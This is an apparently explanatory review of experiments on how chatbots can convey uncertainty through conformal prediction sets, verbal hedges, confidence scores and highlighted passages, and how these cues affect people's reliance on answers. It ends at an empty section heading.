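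Large sets are a serious practical problem when there are many possible labels. The researchers built sets for 25,000 ordinary images, aiming to include the right label 95% of the time. More than half of the sets had at most one label, but about 5% had more than 60. A list that long shows that the answer is uncertain, but it does little to help a reader choose.

In further randomised trials, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that sets improved people's accuracy more for some groups of items than for others. A common remedy is to make the sets equally likely to contain the right answer for every group, but this made the gains more unequal. It generally requires larger sets for the groups on which the model performs worse, and larger sets help people less. The researchers recommend making the average set size similar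 across groups instead.

#### From fixed labels to free text

The trials gave people fixed lists of labels that always included the right one. A chatbot has no such list of possible answers, so the software has to build the set from a sample of answers. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) explains that a limited sample may contain no acceptable answer, in which case the usual guarantee fails.

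Suppose a chatbot answers each question ten times, and at least one of the ten answers is right for 80% of the questions. A set built from those answers can contain a right answer for at most 80% of the questions, whatever cut-off the developer chooses. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) calls this limit the "matchability ceiling." If the model gives the same false answer all ten times, the set will contain only that answer, and a reader who has learned that small sets mean certainty will have more reason to believe it.

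## Uncertainty stated in words

A chatbot can also warn the reader inside a single answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", which linguists call a hedge. A hedge takes almost no time to read, but it helps only if the model hedges on the answers it is unsure of and the reader understands the phrase as the model uses it. Readers do respond to hedges in experiments. The first condition is harder to meet, because models seldom hedge unless told to, and they use the same phrase at very different levels of confidence.

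### What a hedge can tell a reader

Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 150 have a hedge, and 60 of those (40%) are wrong. Of the 850 answers without one, 40 are wrong, or just under 5%. In general,

O_hedged = O × (h_wrong / h_right)

where O is the odds that any answer is wrong, O_hedged is the odds that a hedged answer is wrong, and h_wrong and h_right are the shares of wrong and right answers that have a hedge. In the example, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 6 to 9. If the chatbot hedged on answers at random, the ratio would be 1 and the hedge would tell the reader nothing.

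It is better to check all 150 hedged answers, which would catch 60 of the 100 errors. A reader who treats the hedge as politeness will accept the 60 wrong answers, and one who treats it as a refusal will discard the 90 right ones.

### How people respond to a hedge

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on 404 US adults in September 2023. Everyone answered the same eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The answers were lightly edited replies from Microsoft's Copilot, four right and four wrong.

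One of these groups saw plain answers. In the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but…"). The table gives the researchers' estimates, which adjust for differences between participants and between questions.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
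|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | – | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

(For the group without AI, "agreed" means that people reached the same answer by themselves.)

First-person hedges lowered agreement and confidence and raised accuracy, all by statistically significant amounts. Impersonal hedges had smaller, non-significant effects in the same direction. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on any of the three measures, which weakens the support for Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the precise wording matters.

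The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. Accuracy probably rose for two other reasons. When an AI is wrong half the time, almost any extra caution helps. Participants could also look things up, and those in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones. Even a random hedge can help if it leads people to check the answer, because checking can separate right answers from wrong ones.

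First-person hedges also seem to have made people warier of the AI's other answers. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that never saw a hedge. Participants' explanations fit this pattern. About 21% of the first-person group blamed the hedges on the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. This breakdown was exploratory, though, and each group had fewer than 100 people.

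The people without AI did best, but only because this AI was so unreliable. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate one, those who saw its plain answers would do better than those without AI once it was right about 75% of the time.

A pilot study also suggests that hedges prompt people to check answers. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, found that participants opened the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. The study had only six participants, too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

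#### Answers with no hedge

Most chatbot answers contain neither a hedge nor a claim to be certain, and people seem to read them as confident. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 25 people played a trivia game in which they saw a question about a capital city and only the opening words of an AI's reply. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time after confident openings such as "I'm certain it's" and after plain ones such as "The answer is", but about 10% of the time after hedges.

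In a longer version, players saw 50 full answers, half of them wrong, and learned after each one whether they had been right to rely on it. When the AI hedged on every wrong answer and sounded sure of every right one, players correctly decided whether to rely on it 97% of the time.

For another group, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but confidently worded. These players chose correctly 76% of the time in the first 20 rounds and only 86% of the time in the remaining 30, even though the wording was by then completely reliable. A third group, which saw five right answers with needless hedges, scored 66% at first and then recovered to 98%. Confident errors therefore lowered scores for longer than needless hedges did. Each group had only 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude people who were not trying, so the exact figures are uncertain.

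### How models use hedges

The chatbots of 2023 rarely hedged. Zhou and colleagues put 284 exam questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. When the researchers asked only the question, 5% of the answers contained a phrase expressing confidence or doubt. When they also asked for such a phrase, 65% did, but the models were wrong in 47% of the answers that sounded sure. They were wrong in 68% of the hedged answers, so the hedges carried some information.

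Models from 2024 and early 2025 had much the same habit. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested 16 of them, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They estimated a model's confidence in a claim from how many of 20 repeated answers supported it, and had another model rate how decisive the wording was. The score for an answer with N claims is

F = 1 − (1/N) Σ_n |d_n − c_n|

where d_n is the decisiveness of claim n and c_n is the model's confidence in it, both from 0 to 1. The researchers then averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally. A model that is fully decisive about everything gets 0.5 by this method. Without instructions to hedge, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and often sounded certain even when their repeated answers disagreed widely. With the best of four simple instructions for each set of questions, the averages rose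 to between 0.50 and 0.62.

Telling a model to hedge when unsure helps some models far more than others. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, measured how well hedges separated right answers from wrong ones on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. By default, the AUC was 0.50 for GPT-5, no better than chance, and 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4. Telling the models to hedge if unsure raised Claude's AUC to 0.82 but GPT-5's only to 0.53. GPT-5 did better with more room to reason before answering. These figures come from software that converts each phrase into a number consistently, so human readers would probably learn less from the same wording.

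A model's hedges could still be useful if it used them in its own way, provided each phrase always meant the same thing. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told each model to hedge when unsure and calculated its average confidence when it used a given phrase. That average was off by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model, on new questions from the same test, and by 12 to 29 points on a different test. For GPT-5, the error grew from 11 points to 26.

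Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one test to the next, but much of this consistency came from unhedged sentences. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rank correlation between tests was 0.86 with those sentences included and 0.39 without them. So a reader can learn something from whether such a model hedged, but much less from whether it chose "probably" or "possibly".

Models may also give the least information about uncertainty when the reader most needs a warning. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

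### Faithful uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose a standard for hedges that they call faithful uncertainty. Under this standard, "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. They would also reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states without qualification, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge would count as a hypothesis for the reader to consider.

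Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. If it can only answer or decline, it must either give the reader 40 unmarked errors or withhold 60 right answers. By hedging, it can give all 100 answers and warn the reader that each might be wrong. Yona and colleagues compare this to trusting a doctor who distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis she is still testing.

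There is some evidence that readers benefit when an answer's wording matches the model's confidence. In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when it did.

A model that said "I am uncertain" exactly when its answers were inconsistent would still not flag the errors it repeats. In the finance test that Zhang, Gondara and Novikova gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, inconsistent answers were more than five times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones, so this warning would have been useful. But about 60% of the errors were consistent, so the models would have labeled them "I am confident".

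On harder questions, the phrase "I am confident" could be nearly useless to a reader. When GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions consistently, the phrase would have described the model accurately but still misled the reader about half the time.

Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only better knowledge can fix them. That describes the model fairly, but a reader who sees "I am confident" will take it as a claim about the facts, not as a prediction that the chatbot would give the same answer again. Developers could use less confident wording on subjects where a model's consistent answers are often wrong. This would be more useful to readers, but the wording would no longer reflect only the model's own state.

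Training a model to be faithful is also difficult. Developers usually teach a style with a fixed set of example answers, but the right hedge depends on what the model knows at the time. If an example has the model write "I don't know" about a fact it has learned, it teaches the model to express false doubt. A model might also learn a crude rule, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure, regardless of its own confidence. And a single phrase can hide different reasons for doubt, such as an ambiguous question, which needs to be clarified, or a fact the model doesn't recall, which calls for a search.

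### What the same words mean to different readers

Readers would disagree about what a model's words for uncertainty mean even if the model used them with perfect consistency. In 1964, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent published guidelines on what probabilities such words should stand for. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reports that later surveys found people's readings agreed with Kent's guidelines to some extent. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people's readings of some of these words but not others.

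Even a single reader may take a phrase to cover a range of probabilities. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) showed native speakers of seven languages 80 answers with various hedges and asked for the lowest and highest confidence the AI seemed to have in each. In English, the average range was 39% to 61%. Different readers can also choose different ranges. Tao and colleagues argue that one person could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% and another 70%.

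Terranova and colleagues also found that Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher figures to the most doubtful phrases than speakers of most other languages did, and that Japanese speakers gave lower figures to the most confident ones. But each language had only seven to ten readers, and the phrases differed between languages.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that how people express doubt depends on their speaking habits and social rank as well as on how unsure they are. In a language where people routinely soften what they say, a hedge may therefore be a weaker sign of doubt.

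Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, found signs that extra hedging in Japanese gave users little extra protection against overreliance. They had three groups of 45 bilingual people play a trivia game half in English and half in French, German or Japanese. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, much as Japanese speakers do, but the players were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese. They relied more on confident answers in Japanese too, doing so 79% of the time, compared with an average of 66% in English across all three groups.

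Together with Liu and Cohan's results, this suggests treating a hedge as a reason to check the answer. Its exact wording is a poor guide to the probability that the answer is correct. A percentage would be less ambiguous, but it could be just as wrong.

### The cost of hedging everything

A company worried about errors could make its chatbot hedge on every answer. The hedges might be accurate on average, but readers could not use them to decide which answers to doubt.

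Liu and colleagues' scoring formula does not fully penalise a model for hedging every claim equally. A model that worded every claim with a decisiveness of 0.5 would score 0.75, because its wording would differ from its confidence by 0.25 on average. That is well above the 0.62 that the best models averaged with simple instructions. A high score therefore needs a second check that the model's hedges vary with its confidence.

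Needless hedges also make people less likely to answer correctly. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, when the AI was right, people in the impersonal group answered correctly 95% of the time if its answer had no hedge and 83% of the time if it had one. When the AI was wrong, a hedge raised their accuracy from 33% to 48%. If they responded the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, hedging every answer would lower their accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The first-person hedge would lower accuracy by only 2 or 3 points.

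Over time, readers might stop noticing the hedges. Some participants already suspected that the hedges were unrelated to the answer, and were there because the company wanted to avoid liability or because a rule required a caveat on medical advice. A reader who believes this has no reason to treat a hedged answer differently from an unhedged one.

### Whether training and users favour confidence

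Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and Zhou and colleagues blame this training for how rarely chatbots hedge. They compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from before and after the training. The earlier versions hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the later versions expressed certainty more often. The researchers also tested a public reward model, which predicts human ratings. It gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

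The human ratings behind that program show a much weaker preference. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.5% of those they preferred. Raters may have rejected some of the hedged texts for being less informative rather than for the hedge itself. Phrases expressing certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.9% against 2.7%), so raters seem to have liked plain statements best. People rely on plain statements about as often as on confident ones, so a preference for plain statements affects readers much as a preference for confident ones would.

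Later studies suggest that training can improve some of the ways a model expresses doubt. Terranova and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions made their token probabilities less well calibrated but their stated confidence better calibrated. Liu and colleagues followed Tulu 3, an open model, through three stages of training. Over those stages, its faithfulness score rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.55, when the researchers told it to hedge, and stayed at about 0.4 when they didn't. This kind of training seems to help a model hedge on request but leave its default style as decisive as before.

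Developers can also train a model to hedge without being told to. Tao and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using 8,000 examples in which the wording matched how consistent the model's own answers had been. The AUC of its hedges rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on one set of factual questions, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA.

Companies may still hesitate to add hedges if hedges drive users away. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges lowered people's wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, even though they helped people get more answers right. Impersonal hedges did not lower it (3.36), but they did not clearly improve accuracy either.

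Liu and colleagues found that human judges preferred answers with more faithful hedges 83% of the time. This doesn't contradict the result above, because the judges compared those answers with ones from a model given a basic instruction to hedge, not with plain answers. The finding shows only that people prefer good hedges to poor ones.

To answer the objection that users like decisive answers, Yona and colleagues would limit where hedges appear. They would keep hedges out of creative writing and, in a long answer, hedge only the doubtful part, such as one date or one line of code. The reader would then know which part to check.

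## Confidence scores, labels and highlighted passages

An interface can also show doubt separately from the answer's wording, with a percentage, a label such as "low confidence", or colour on the passages most likely to be wrong. These cues are easier to spot than a hedge within a sentence, and colour shows readers where to look. In experiments, they often change how many answers people accept, but they rarely help people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Highlighting helped most in an experiment where the researchers made sure that the highlighted figures were usually wrong and that participants could easily check them.

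### What people think "85% confident" means

In March 2025, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight US chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a medicine's side effects. One version had "85%" under the first reply and "30%" under the second. Others used labels, symbols, or wording that sounded more or less confident. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was. Most preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact.

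Interviewees disagreed about what the confidence percentage measured. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked its answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

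These readings lead to different expectations. If 85% is the share of claims that are right, an answer with 20 claims contains three false ones. If it is the chance that the whole answer is right, the answer probably contains no false claims. A reader who takes the number as proof that the answer has already been checked has no reason to look for false claims.

The interviewees could accept a low score on an answer that turned out to be right, but not a high score on a wrong one. One said they would be "very mad" about the latter and would probably stop using AI. That is a harsh standard, since even a perfectly calibrated chatbot is wrong about one time in seven when it shows a score of 85%.

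### An experiment with 5,151 people

Warren and colleagues then tested such cues on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person looked at a screenshot of one question and answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one. The wrong answers included advice to water the plant every day and to start labetalol at five times the dose in the correct answer.

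One group saw no cue. Each of the other groups saw a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons alone, or source icons with confident or doubtful wording.

On average, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.63. This difference corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.55. The type of cue explained only about 0.2% of the variation in these ratings. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no two types differed significantly.

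The level of confidence had a clearer effect. People rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 on average and those marked low-confidence at 3.62, a difference about as large as the one between right and wrong answers. The confidence labels changed ratings by similar amounts for right and wrong answers, so people rated wrong answers marked high-confidence about as accurate as right answers marked low-confidence.

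The researchers paired high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers, so the confidence shown could not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The experiment measures how strongly people react to a confidence cue, and an accurate cue might have been more useful. People also gave only ratings and made no decision that depended on the answer.

Most interviewees preferred percentages, but in the experiment percentages produced the lowest initial trust and labels the highest, though the gap was small. "30%" may sound worse than "low confidence". If the answer really had a 30% chance of being right, the lower trust would not mean that the percentage was a bad cue.

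Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of cue no longer affected their trust. This isn't surprising, since they no longer needed a cue to judge the answer. But the level of confidence still affected how far trust changed. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence, and high confidence lowered trust more when the answer was wrong. People who saw high confidence may have started with more trust, which could explain part of their larger drop.

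Warren and colleagues suggest that developers should therefore err on the side of low scores. Lower scores might reduce disappointment after an error, but would probably also lead people to reject more correct answers.

The paper also suggests that confidence cues work less well for medical questions, where 79% of survey respondents wanted to know when a chatbot was unsure. The evidence for this difference is weak. People were warier of medical answers in general, but the tests did not show that high or low confidence affected them differently on medical questions than on other subjects.

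### One score, scored steps or coloured words

A single score can't show which part of an answer is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of detail in showing uncertainty. Its 192 US participants, mostly graduates and none with a medical job, answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions using prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. They could open links in the answers or search the web in a side panel.

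One group of 48 saw plain answers. A second group also saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that linked the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A fourth saw the answer's words shaded red, with darker shades for greater uncertainty.

The model supplied the first two kinds of score itself when the researchers asked for them. They calculated the score for each word from its token probabilities:

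u = 1 − exp((1/n) Σ_i ln p_i)

Here n is the number of tokens in the word and p_i is the probability the model gave the i-th token. If a word has three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%, its uncertainty is 29%.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
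| One score | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Scored steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Coloured words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Coloured words raised agreement with the AI by about 6 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy did not improve. The other two displays had no significant effect on agreement, but they made people slightly less confident in their own answers.

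These figures come from the paper's text, where the rates for right and wrong answers average to the overall rates. Some of the figures in a table in the paper are different. There, agreement with wrong answers is 47.2% for the plain group and 58.3% for the group with coloured words. On those figures, colouring increased acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right ones by only 6, which would be a worse result. The researchers' test found no significant difference between its effects on right and wrong answers.

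#### Fewer searches, but better aimed

The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it ran a web search on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% in the plain group, and clicked links on 31.8%, compared with 55.7%. The size of the drop in clicks is doubtful, because the paper's separate click rates for the diagram group, 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, don't average to 31.8%.

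Villavicencio and colleagues worry that people will treat a clear display of uncertainty as a substitute for outside evidence. Their search figures allow a more favourable reading, that the diagram mainly reduced searches that couldn't have prevented an error. People with the diagram searched on 33.9% of questions when the AI was wrong, about as often as the plain group, and on 15.7% when it was right, much less often than the plain group. The plain group did not search significantly more when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

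Better-aimed searches still did not produce more correct answers. The questions were hard enough that people could find a relevant page and still not know the answer. One participant reported searching carefully and feeling very confident, but got half of the questions right. The confidence scores may also have misled people, because the researchers deliberately left them uncalibrated, as they would be in current systems.

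The three displays differed in their level of detail, how they looked and how the scores were calculated, so the experiment can't show that the level of detail caused the differences in results. Participants were particularly divided over the coloured words. Some used them to decide what to check, while others found them distracting "visual noise".

### Why acceptance can change when judgement doesn't

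Suppose each answer strikes a reader as more or less convincing, and let x stand for that impression. A cue adds an amount b, which can be negative, and the reader accepts the answer when

x + b > t

where t is how convinced the reader needs to be. If b is the same for every answer, the cue has the same effect as a change in t. The reader accepts more answers or fewer, but still finds the same answers more convincing than the others, so the AUC stays the same. To improve discrimination, a cue has to raise x more for right answers than for wrong ones.

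The table shows a reader who at first accepts 80 of 100 right answers and 50 of 100 wrong ones. We assume that x follows a bell curve for each kind of answer, and that a cue raises or lowers x by half a standard deviation.

| Cue | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 50 | 0.72 |
| Raises x for every answer | 91 | 69 | 0.72 |
| Lowers x for every answer | 63 | 31 | 0.72 |
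| Raises x for 80% of right and 40% of wrong answers, lowers it for the rest | 85 | 46 | 0.79 |

The third row would look like a success in a study that measured only overreliance, because the reader accepts 19 fewer wrong answers. But the reader also rejects 17 more correct answers. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, this reader's accuracy would fall from 77% to 64%.

The coloured words in the medical experiment had an effect like the second row. Most words in a fluent answer are easy for the model to predict, so most of the text is unshaded, which may reassure readers. More agreement can help when the AI is usually right. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, coloured words would raise their accuracy from 81% to 86%. They would still be more accurate if they accepted every answer, and they would be no better at finding the wrong ones.

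Like a useful hedge, the improvement in the last row requires a cue that is related to the truth and a reader who responds to it.

### A disclaimer, coloured words or a withheld answer

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three ways of making people more careful. The 400 US participants answered two logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars from photographs. They answered each question on their own, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers paid a small bonus for right answers and told participants not to use other sources.

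One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer telling them to verify it and adapt it to their problem. A third group saw tokens highlighted in strong red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was higher but still below about 61%. The fourth group saw an argument that pointed to an answer without stating it, or a calculation with the last step missing.

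The table covers logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With coloured words | 52% | 38% |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% |

Coloured words and implicit answers significantly reduced how often people accepted wrong advice. People in those groups also accepted correct advice less often, though that drop could be due to chance. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, those shown coloured words would make the right choice in 53% of disagreements, compared with 64% for those given plain advice.

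The word colours were probably a poor guide to begin with, because the researchers steered the model's recommendations to get both right and wrong advice to show. When an argument is written that way, the probability of each word may reveal little about whether the conclusion is true.

#### The disclaimer result

The researchers' combined measure was the rate at which people accepted right advice divided by the rate at which they accepted wrong advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved this ratio, from 1.17 to 1.62. Such a ratio can mislead because it can also rise when people accept less of both kinds of advice. If someone goes from accepting 90% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice to accepting 20% and 10%, the ratio rises from 1.1 to 2, although the gap stays at 10 percentage points. With the disclaimer, however, people accepted less of the wrong advice and slightly more of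 the right advice.

The disclaimer's effect is still hard to explain, because the same sentence appeared under every piece of advice and so couldn't show which advice was wrong. It may have prompted people to reread the argument, and a careful reader can catch a flaw in a logic question. If so, it would help less with a question of fact, where rereading the answer adds no evidence. The improvement was only just significant (p = 0.04) and did not appear with the jars.

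Bo and colleagues also doubt that the effect would last, since people learn to ignore a warning that is always there. Each participant in the experiment saw the warning only four times. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the same concern about chatbots in medicine and finance, where the same disclaimer appears with many kinds of answer.

#### The jars and people's confidence

For the jars, advice counted as good if it was closer to the truth than the person's own estimate. People given plain advice moved more than halfway towards it 80% of the time when it was good and 61% of the time when it was bad. When the advice left out the last step of the calculation, both figures were 45%, so people did not favour good advice over bad. Many may have been unwilling to finish the calculation. Relative to the time they took over their first estimate, people given the incomplete calculation also spent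 nearly twice as long on the advice as those given plain advice.

Coloured words made people less willing to adopt the AI's estimate outright. People adopted 30% of the good advice with coloured words and 47% without them. For bad advice, the rates were 23% and 32%.

On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or ignored the advice than after they had made the right choice. Within individual groups, this pattern was significant only for people who saw coloured words. The colours also made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the plain group did, but did not make them doubt their wrong choices.

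### Where highlighting helped

People who saw coloured figures did much better than people who didn't in an experiment on choosing a car. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 120 people to decide which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. They made three such choices using a search tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and could ask it more than one question about each choice.

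The tool usually gave correct figures for the first two choices. For the third, its first reply often gave one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made a roomy car look small. One group saw plain text. A second group saw figures in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third group saw the red but not the green.

On the third choice, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right car, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red. All three groups did well on the first two choices.

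The colours worked because people asked follow-up questions. The table shows how many of the people whose first question covered the whole comparison then asked a useful follow-up.

| | Second choice, tool right | Third choice, tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2 of 19 (11%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| Coloured figures | 5 of 24 (21%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |

People who saw plain text checked wrong answers no more often than right ones. People who saw coloured figures checked somewhat more often overall, and much more often when the tool was wrong. The last row of the earlier table shows the same pattern, except that here people used the cue to decide what to check rather than what to reject. Their ratings of the tool's reliability did not fall significantly.

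The conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers chose a question that the model was likely to answer wrongly and with low confidence. They also gave the tool the true measurements for every query except the first one on the third choice, so a follow-up question usually produced the correct figure. A real model can give a false figure with high confidence, or repeat it when the user asks again. A car's cargo space is also a single number, so a red mark on it shows exactly what to check.

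### When even accurate highlights fail

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, asked whether a chatbot should show doubtful passages at all. They gave 148 IBM employees short biographies written by ChatGPT in which about 43% of the facts were wrong. Depending on the group, the false facts appeared as normal, were highlighted in orange, were left out, or were replaced with vaguer wording, such as "another country" instead of "Paris". A fifth group saw the true facts highlighted in blue. Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could check the person's Wikipedia page.

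| Biography | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Plain | 78% |
| False facts highlighted | 66% |
| True facts highlighted | 78% |
| False facts removed | 86% |
| False facts made vague | 90% |

The highlights were accurate, because people had checked every fact beforehand, but participants who saw false facts highlighted did worst. They did significantly worse than participants who saw those facts removed or made vague, but not significantly worse than those who saw plain text. They also opened the Wikipedia page least often (37% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% in the other groups), though this could be due to chance. With about 30 people in each group, their low score may also be partly due to chance, but it suggests that people may not use a cue even when it is right.

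Do and Geyer conclude that hiding doubtful content can be better than highlighting it. Their experiment favored hiding, because when the false facts were removed, participants could treat a statement's absence from the biography as a sign that it was false. Real software would also remove some true facts and leave some false ones, and readers couldn't see either mistake. Making a doubtful claim vaguer is probably safer than removing it, since "in the 1950s" still gives the reader something to look up.

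#### What people like

People like highlights when they can see the evidence beside them. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 208 people in total, in which participants saw an answer next to a source text. In the first, the answer was about Beyoncé's films, and about half of it was wrong. Participants compared plain text with versions that coloured every part of the answer from red to green, coloured only the doubtful parts, or added numerical scores. They liked the version with every phrase coloured best, and found it easier to check than plain text.

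They also trusted the system more when it showed scores, even though half of the answer was wrong. That may be reasonable, because a system that marks its own errors is more useful than one that doesn't. In an earlier paper on the same designs, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people who first thought a flawed answer was accurate trusted the system less once the scores exposed its errors. But the researchers wrote the scores by hand to match the source, and the results are only participants' ratings. The results don't show that anyone would catch more errors with scores from real software.

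### Which quantity to show

Token probabilities are easy to obtain, but they measure how predictable a word was, not how likely a claim is to be true. A model might split its probability between "began" and "started" in a correct sentence, and assign nearly all of it to a single false date in another.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) compared two ways of highlighting an AI tool's code suggestions in a study of 30 programmers. One marked the tokens with the lowest probability, and the other marked the tokens that a second model predicted a programmer would change. Programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits only with the second.

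For factual answers, a better measure is how consistent a claim is with the model's other answers to the same question. *SpanUQ* (2026) scores each passage this way. Independent reviewers checked 2,000 passages from Qwen3-14B, a small open model. They judged 77.7% of the 291 high-uncertainty passages to be wrong, and 8.6% of the rest. If an interface highlighted those 291 passages, about 15% of the total, a reader who checked them would find about 61% of the errors. The interface would also highlight about 4% of the correct passages.

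That is far more useful than colour that follows word choice. But about 147 errors would remain unhighlighted, because the model made the same false claim every time. A reader who assumes unhighlighted text has been verified would be more likely to miss them.

An interface can also highlight support instead of doubt. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models tag the facts in their answers that came from the question. When people had limited time, these highlights helped them recognise right answers but made them more likely to believe wrong ones. A model can quote a fact correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

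### How much detail to give

The confidence score for a long answer depends on whether it covers each claim or the whole answer. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, each with an independent 97% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who saw only one could easily misjudge the answer.

A single score suits an answer that makes one claim, such as a date or a dose. In a longer answer, highlighting each doubtful claim would show the reader what to look up. Shading each word is too much for many readers, and they often can't check a doubtful word by itself. The red figures in the car experiment were an exception because each number was a complete claim.

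Designers also have to decide how much to highlight. A low threshold catches more errors but highlights so much text that people may stop looking, while a high one leaves more errors unmarked. Programmers in the code experiment asked to set the threshold themselves, and Villavicencio and colleagues gave people a control for setting it. Letting readers choose makes sense because the right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which the reader usually knows better than the developer.

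### How to explain the score

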